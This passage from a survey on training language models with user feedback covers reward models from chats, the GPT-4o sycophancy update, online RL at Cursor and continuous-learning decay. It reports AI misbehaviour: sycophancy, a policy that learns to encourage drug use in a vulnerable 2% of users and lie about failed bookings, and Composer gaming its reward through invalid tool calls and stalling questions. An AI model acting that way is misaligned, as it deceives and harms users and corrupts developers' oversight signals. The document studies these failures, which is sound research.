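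The paper's own method raised the averages to 55.9 and 53.2 without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It first splits a user's reply into parts that should affect the model differently. For example, a factual correction should change the model's default behaviour, a request for a cooking analogy should apply only in similar situations, and an unrelated request for a poem should have no effect. The model then learns to predict, without seeing the corrections, what it would have predicted if it had seen them. A second component adds optional refinements where they seem appropriate.

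These gains came from simulated feedback. By Li and colleagues' criteria, feedback was relevant, specific and practical enough to use in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Their method's gains were smaller on real feedback.

### Reward models from real chats

Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model instead. A language model sorted users' replies into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit praise, and the team discarded the neutral ones. To find more positive examples, they counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. This gave 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

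For each response, the reward model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The response's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. This score has a fixed meaning across prompts, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, because it predicts a level of satisfaction rather than the winner of a comparison.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WildReward, was competitive with reward models trained on preference pairs, though not on every test. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, against 95.1% for the best of the others. On a test where the worse answer is often presented more attractively, it scored 69.7%, ahead of the next best at 62.8%. Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users gave a better reward model.

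A few bad labels had a large effect. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. This raised the share of cases in which the 4-billion-parameter reward model correctly preferred a refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, the share in which it correctly preferred the helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop the team doesn't discuss.

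The team used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on about 20,000 prompts. The averages below cover six tests of maths, knowledge, instruction following and chat.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.1 |
| Offline DPO with WildReward | 58.6 |
| Online DPO with a conventional reward model | 60.4 |
| Online DPO with WildReward | 62.6 |

Offline DPO barely helped, even though WildReward had labelled its pairs too. The online version sampled eight responses per prompt instead of four, which may explain a little of the difference, but the result fits the earlier evidence that fresh samples matter. Peng and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning, which they considered expensive and hard to stabilise. Their experiment is the clearest sign so far that a developer can benefit from user reactions without PPO or GRPO. But a language model interpreted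 all the replies, so WildReward may have learned some of that model's judgement along with the users'.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user reactions was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

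*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with many reward signals. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

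Adding a reward can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, but in Meta's, helpfulness fell from 70% of the total in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive version, although its own weight was 0.7 in both.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. Those user tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the model had trained on, so a model that had learned to attract approval would do well on them whether or not its answers had improved.

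OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be hard. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much more difficult to predict from individual responses. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

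The episode is evidence about the reward, but not about whether reinforcement learning works better than DPO, because OpenAI didn't compare training methods. OpenAI also didn't test how much each change had contributed.

### Manipulation without a reward model

A direct method has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that this makes it safer. The paper describes the training as reinforcement learning, but the optimiser was KTO. In each round, simulated users talked to the current policy and rated the conversations, and KTO trained the policy on the best- and worst-rated ones.

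The policy began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and liked being encouraged. The policy learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error. The policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
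- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they had gone ahead. The policy learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, the policy learned to agree with their views, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a more realistic version of the therapy chats, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and the rest preferred responsible advice. The policy learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged only them.

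The majority's preference for responsible advice doesn't protect vulnerable users. Suppose 98% of users rate responsible advice 1 and encouragement 0, while the vulnerable 2% do the opposite. A policy that always gives responsible advice averages 0.98, one that always encourages averages 0.02, and one that gives each group the answer it prefers averages 1. Training for higher ratings therefore favours the last policy, which targets vulnerable users and would score slightly higher than the responsible policy in a user test.

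The safeguards the team tried worked only partly. Mixing in public safety data, up to three quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy chats but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the policy stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Scores on existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and did not change at all for the policy that targeted only 2% of users.

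All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They acknowledge that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often it would happen with real people.

Avoiding PPO and a separate reward model isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Williams and colleagues expect it under any method that optimises imperfect feedback well, and in early tests a variant of expert iteration gave similar results to KTO. Repeatedly collecting new conversations probably matters more than the loss. A safety-trained model rarely encourages drug use, so a fixed log of its conversations would contain few examples for KTO to reinforce. When new conversations are collected in every round, a slightly more permissive answer can earn a good rating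 in one round and become the starting point for the next.

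## Updating a model continuously while people use it

In continuous training, the developer deploys a model, records how people react, turns the reactions into scores or corrections, updates the weights, tests the new version and deploys it, then repeats the process with data from that version. In 2022 a round took about a week, and by 2026 some companies had cut it to a few hours. Training on new conversations in every round can build up a bad habit, but a developer who stops collecting them trains on the behaviour of a model that people no longer use.

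### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. About once a week, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models on the combined data. They then used those reward models to train new policies instead of continuing to train the previous ones.

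The team updated the model continuously to improve the reward model at high scores, where it was unreliable because the early data contained few very good responses. To measure this unreliability, they split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. A policy trained for high scores writes the kind of response that the early data lacked, so new comparisons of its responses help fill the gap. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, and the team partly offset this by deploying several versions at once.

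A controlled experiment separated the effect of newer data from that of more data by training two policies' reward models on the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. The first reward model's comparisons were mostly of responses from the earliest models. The second's were split equally among responses from those models, from models that used an early reward model to pick their best response, and from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

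This is evidence for collecting new human labels on the current policy's responses. It is weak evidence on whether reinforcement learning outperforms DPO, which appeared a year later. Meta also collected new comparisons in rounds for Llama 3, but used them for DPO. The crowdworkers were also following instructions, unlike ordinary users.

### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor is a code editor with its own AI models. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains Tab on users' choices.

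Bad suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. A second model can predict whether the user will accept a suggestion and block those that are unlikely to be accepted. GitHub Copilot used such a filter in 2022, with 11 features, and skipped suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's team wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they trained it with rewards.

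In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Other thresholds work the same way. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4, for example, would make a suggestion worth showing only above 40%. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

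To raise the average reward J, the team uses the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; R(s,a)\big]$$

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action (a suggestion or nothing) and R is the reward. Each update makes an action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. The average is over actions that the current policy takes, so averaging over actions logged from an older policy gives the wrong result.

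Suppose the model can make either of two suggestions, A or B, at some point in the code. Users accept A 35% of the time and B 55% of the time, so their expected rewards are 0.10 and 0.30. The old model showed A 90% of the time, while the current model shows each half the time. In the old log, A contributed an average reward of 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 per request and B contributed 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. Applying the formula to that log would move the current model towards showing A 75% of the time, although B is better. Samples from the current model would move it towards B.

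One way to correct for old data is to subtract the average reward. Although this would fix the direction in this example, in other cases it would reinforce suggestions that beat the old model's average but not the current model's. Another way is to weight each old sample by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. This gives the right average, but the estimate becomes very noisy if the old model rarely made the suggestions that matter now.

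Cursor deploys each new version quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release it and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. For example, if they had previously accepted 30% of suggestions, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%.

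Cursor's Tab model learns directly from whether users accept its suggestions. Cursor has little need for a separate model to predict acceptance because it collects so many real reactions every day. Tab therefore isn't RLHF in the two-stage sense of training a reward model and then optimising against it, and its success supports online reinforcement learning more than learned reward models.

Cursor doesn't compare this method with DPO, which could aim for the same threshold. A developer could create preference pairs in which an accepted suggestion beats no suggestion and no suggestion beats a rejected one, then give the first kind three times the weight. The DPO loss would then be lowest when the implicit reward for showing a suggestion is log(3p/(1−p)) higher than for showing nothing, where p is the chance that the user accepts the suggestion. This difference is positive only when p is above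 25%. Using DPO this way would also benefit from fresh samples, but it's unclear whether it would work as well as Cursor's method.

### Composer and its exploits

In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it's much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

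In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns them into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for serious declines, and deploys it if it passes. A round takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version being updated. Even then, the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch. The team expects older data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation.

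Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error. It also doesn't compare the method with DPO or say whether a learned model produces any of the rewards. Composer 1.5 is no longer the latest version, and Cursor attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

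Composer learned at least two ways to avoid negative rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as badly formed commands to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these attempts couldn't earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the code it wrote. Some questions are useful, but the reward never favoured writing the code over asking another question. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Tab has a similar incentive to show nothing when it is unsure, but that incentive is intentional.

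Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, so each exploit works like a bug report. They say this depends on the reward capturing what users want. Programmers can often check whether code works, which makes their reactions more reliable than the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. But Cursor discovered the falling edit rate through monitoring, and a high reward would not have revealed it.

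### When a reward predictor goes stale

When real feedback is slow or expensive to collect, as when experts have to read long documents, developers can use a reward model instead. But Tang and colleagues found that a fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Testing a proposal means training a model, which can take 45 GPU-hours, and testing every proposal in a typical reinforcement learning run could cost over $16 million. They therefore used a second language model as the reward model. It predicted the improvement from each proposal, guided by the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt.

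When those results stayed fixed, the predictor went from useful to harmful. The team compared the predicted advantages, which determine the updates, with the advantages calculated from real experiments. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) fell from 0.69 at step 16 to −0.42 at step 128. The predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%. Random errors alone would have left it near 50%, so the policy must have learned to make proposals that the predictor systematically overrated. By step 64, 79% of the policy's training proposals for one model family included an optimiser change that the predictor wrongly predicted would help and that was harmful in practice.

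Lin, Wang and colleagues also trained a version in which they periodically tested some of the policy's latest proposals and added the results to the predictor's prompt. The predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. When they removed the new results from the prompt at step 96, its accuracy on the same proposals fell from 61% to 46%.

The team's choice of which proposals to test also mattered. With 200 real experiments in total, testing the proposals that the predictor rated highest led to an average improvement of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Testing randomly chosen proposals from the current policy gave 10.8, which was worse than the 14.8 from adding 100 more results to the original set and never updating it. For RLHF, this suggests asking people to check the responses that the reward model scores highest.

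The setting is quite different from training on human preferences. The predictor was a frozen language model reading examples, the feedback was a measured validation loss, and there were no users. A reward model trained on millions of preferences might become outdated more slowly, and fresh reactions from users can be wrong in ways that a measured loss can't.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) found a similar problem in a more subjective task. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the reward model and Claude Opus 4.1 as a stand-in for a human expert. When they kept the reward model fixed, Claude's scores for the stories rose at first but fell within a few hundred steps. At best, the policy achieved 8% of the improvement from training directly on Claude's scores.

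Ye and Benton then fine-tuned the reward model at regular intervals on the expert's written assessments of the latest stories. This achieved about 80% of the improvement with as few as a twentieth of the assessments, and all of it with a third. Some of that gain probably came from fine-tuning the reward model at all, since the unchanged one had only a grading prompt. Reward models trained on the expert's scores without the written comments became unreliable sooner.

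This is a stronger case for a learned reward model than Tab. When good feedback is scarce, a reward model can extend each expert judgement to many new responses, as long as the developer keeps the reward model updated. Neither team compared its method with online DPO using the same updated reward model.

### Learning from users' words and corrections

Users' complaints and corrections often show what a model should have done instead, whereas a score only measures how well it did. Several methods from 2026 train models on this feedback without turning it into a score.

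Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, make use of the fact that a language model can often correct an answer after reading a complaint. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's response and o the user's next message. The method gives the model the same conversation with o included as a hint, then recalculates the probability of each token it wrote. The advantage of token i is

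$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one of the team's examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 80% before the complaint and 8% after it, its advantage would be log 0.1, or −2.3. The update then makes the model less likely to continue after "YES" in response to similar requests. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. The method uses a policy-gradient update, as RLHF does, but has no reward model.

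They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Conversations with feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
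| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they came from raw, unlabelled conversations. Imitating the logged responses was much worse, lowering the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9, while the new method raised it to 46.1.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the responses in those conversations, so the training didn't use the current policy's output. The team tested continuous updates only with simulated users. Qwen3-4B adapted to one user's preferred style within 50 interactions, after which a judge preferred its responses to the original model's over 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could also steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method doesn't distinguish good feedback from malicious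 feedback.

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model write down lessons from its past attempts at a task. They then train it to act as if those lessons were in its prompt, even when they aren't. The improved model attempts the task again, and the cycle repeats. The only feedback is text, such as a message that a move hit a wall.

The team tested this on two simple grid games whose rules the model had to discover. In one, Qwen3-1.7B solved 7.3% of puzzles at first and 31.1% after training on lessons from its own games. Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B's games raised the figure to only 22.7%, perhaps because they relied on strategies the smaller model couldn't carry out. This fits the earlier evidence that a model learns best from its own output. But unlike users' messages, a game's messages are always accurate.

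Corrections can also be used as ordinary training examples. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Tencent, describes a code completion model that learns from the code users eventually write. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the user moves on, it extracts the code that now lies between them, and a language model trims this to what would have made a useful suggestion. The completion model then trains on the result by supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

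Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% among Tencent's own programmers and from 25.0% to 37.6% among external users. A model can raise its acceptance rate just by making fewer suggestions, but the share of users' code that the model wrote also rose, from 36.1% to 40.6% among external users.

These figures don't isolate the benefit of continuous learning, because the team mainly used a fixed set of 50,000 examples and improved how it extracted, checked and mixed them over the five months. In a separate offline test on Python, scores improved as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000. The team also warns that a user's final code may be a quick fix rather than a good solution. Even so, *Echo* shows that a company can learn a lot from users of a deployed model with supervised training alone, when users' corrections supply the right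 answer.

### How continuous learning can decay

Short experiments can miss problems that build up over weeks. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated 127 "lives" of small Qwen3 models, lasting from 14 days to a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge accepted. Most of this training was supervised fine-tuning, with some DPO when a retry succeeded after a failed attempt.

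On WebShop, a simulated online shop, models scored about 13 out of 100 before training. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by day 14. Letting them read the user's reaction didn't prevent the decline. In the year-long runs, models of this kind peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

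Kongsilp also tried a separate, frozen model that judged each attempt from the user's reaction. One version counted polite thanks as success. Three of its five lives collapsed after the first night, when they trained on one to three failed attempts after which the user had thanked the model and left. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their training examples were failures. They had only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that had access to the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline.

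The results were worse when users couldn't tell whether the model had succeeded. In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the model for changes it hadn't made correctly. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model had fallen from 23% to 4%. When the model was trained only on true successes, the rate still fell to 13%, perhaps because most of those successes came from one type of task.

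The models were very small and the users were simulated. On WebShop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of running out of steps. Larger models may evaluate their own outputs better. Kongsilp didn't test reinforcement learning, so the decay isn't evidence that RLHF would have lasted longer, and a reward model trained on the same polite thanks would have rewarded the same failures.
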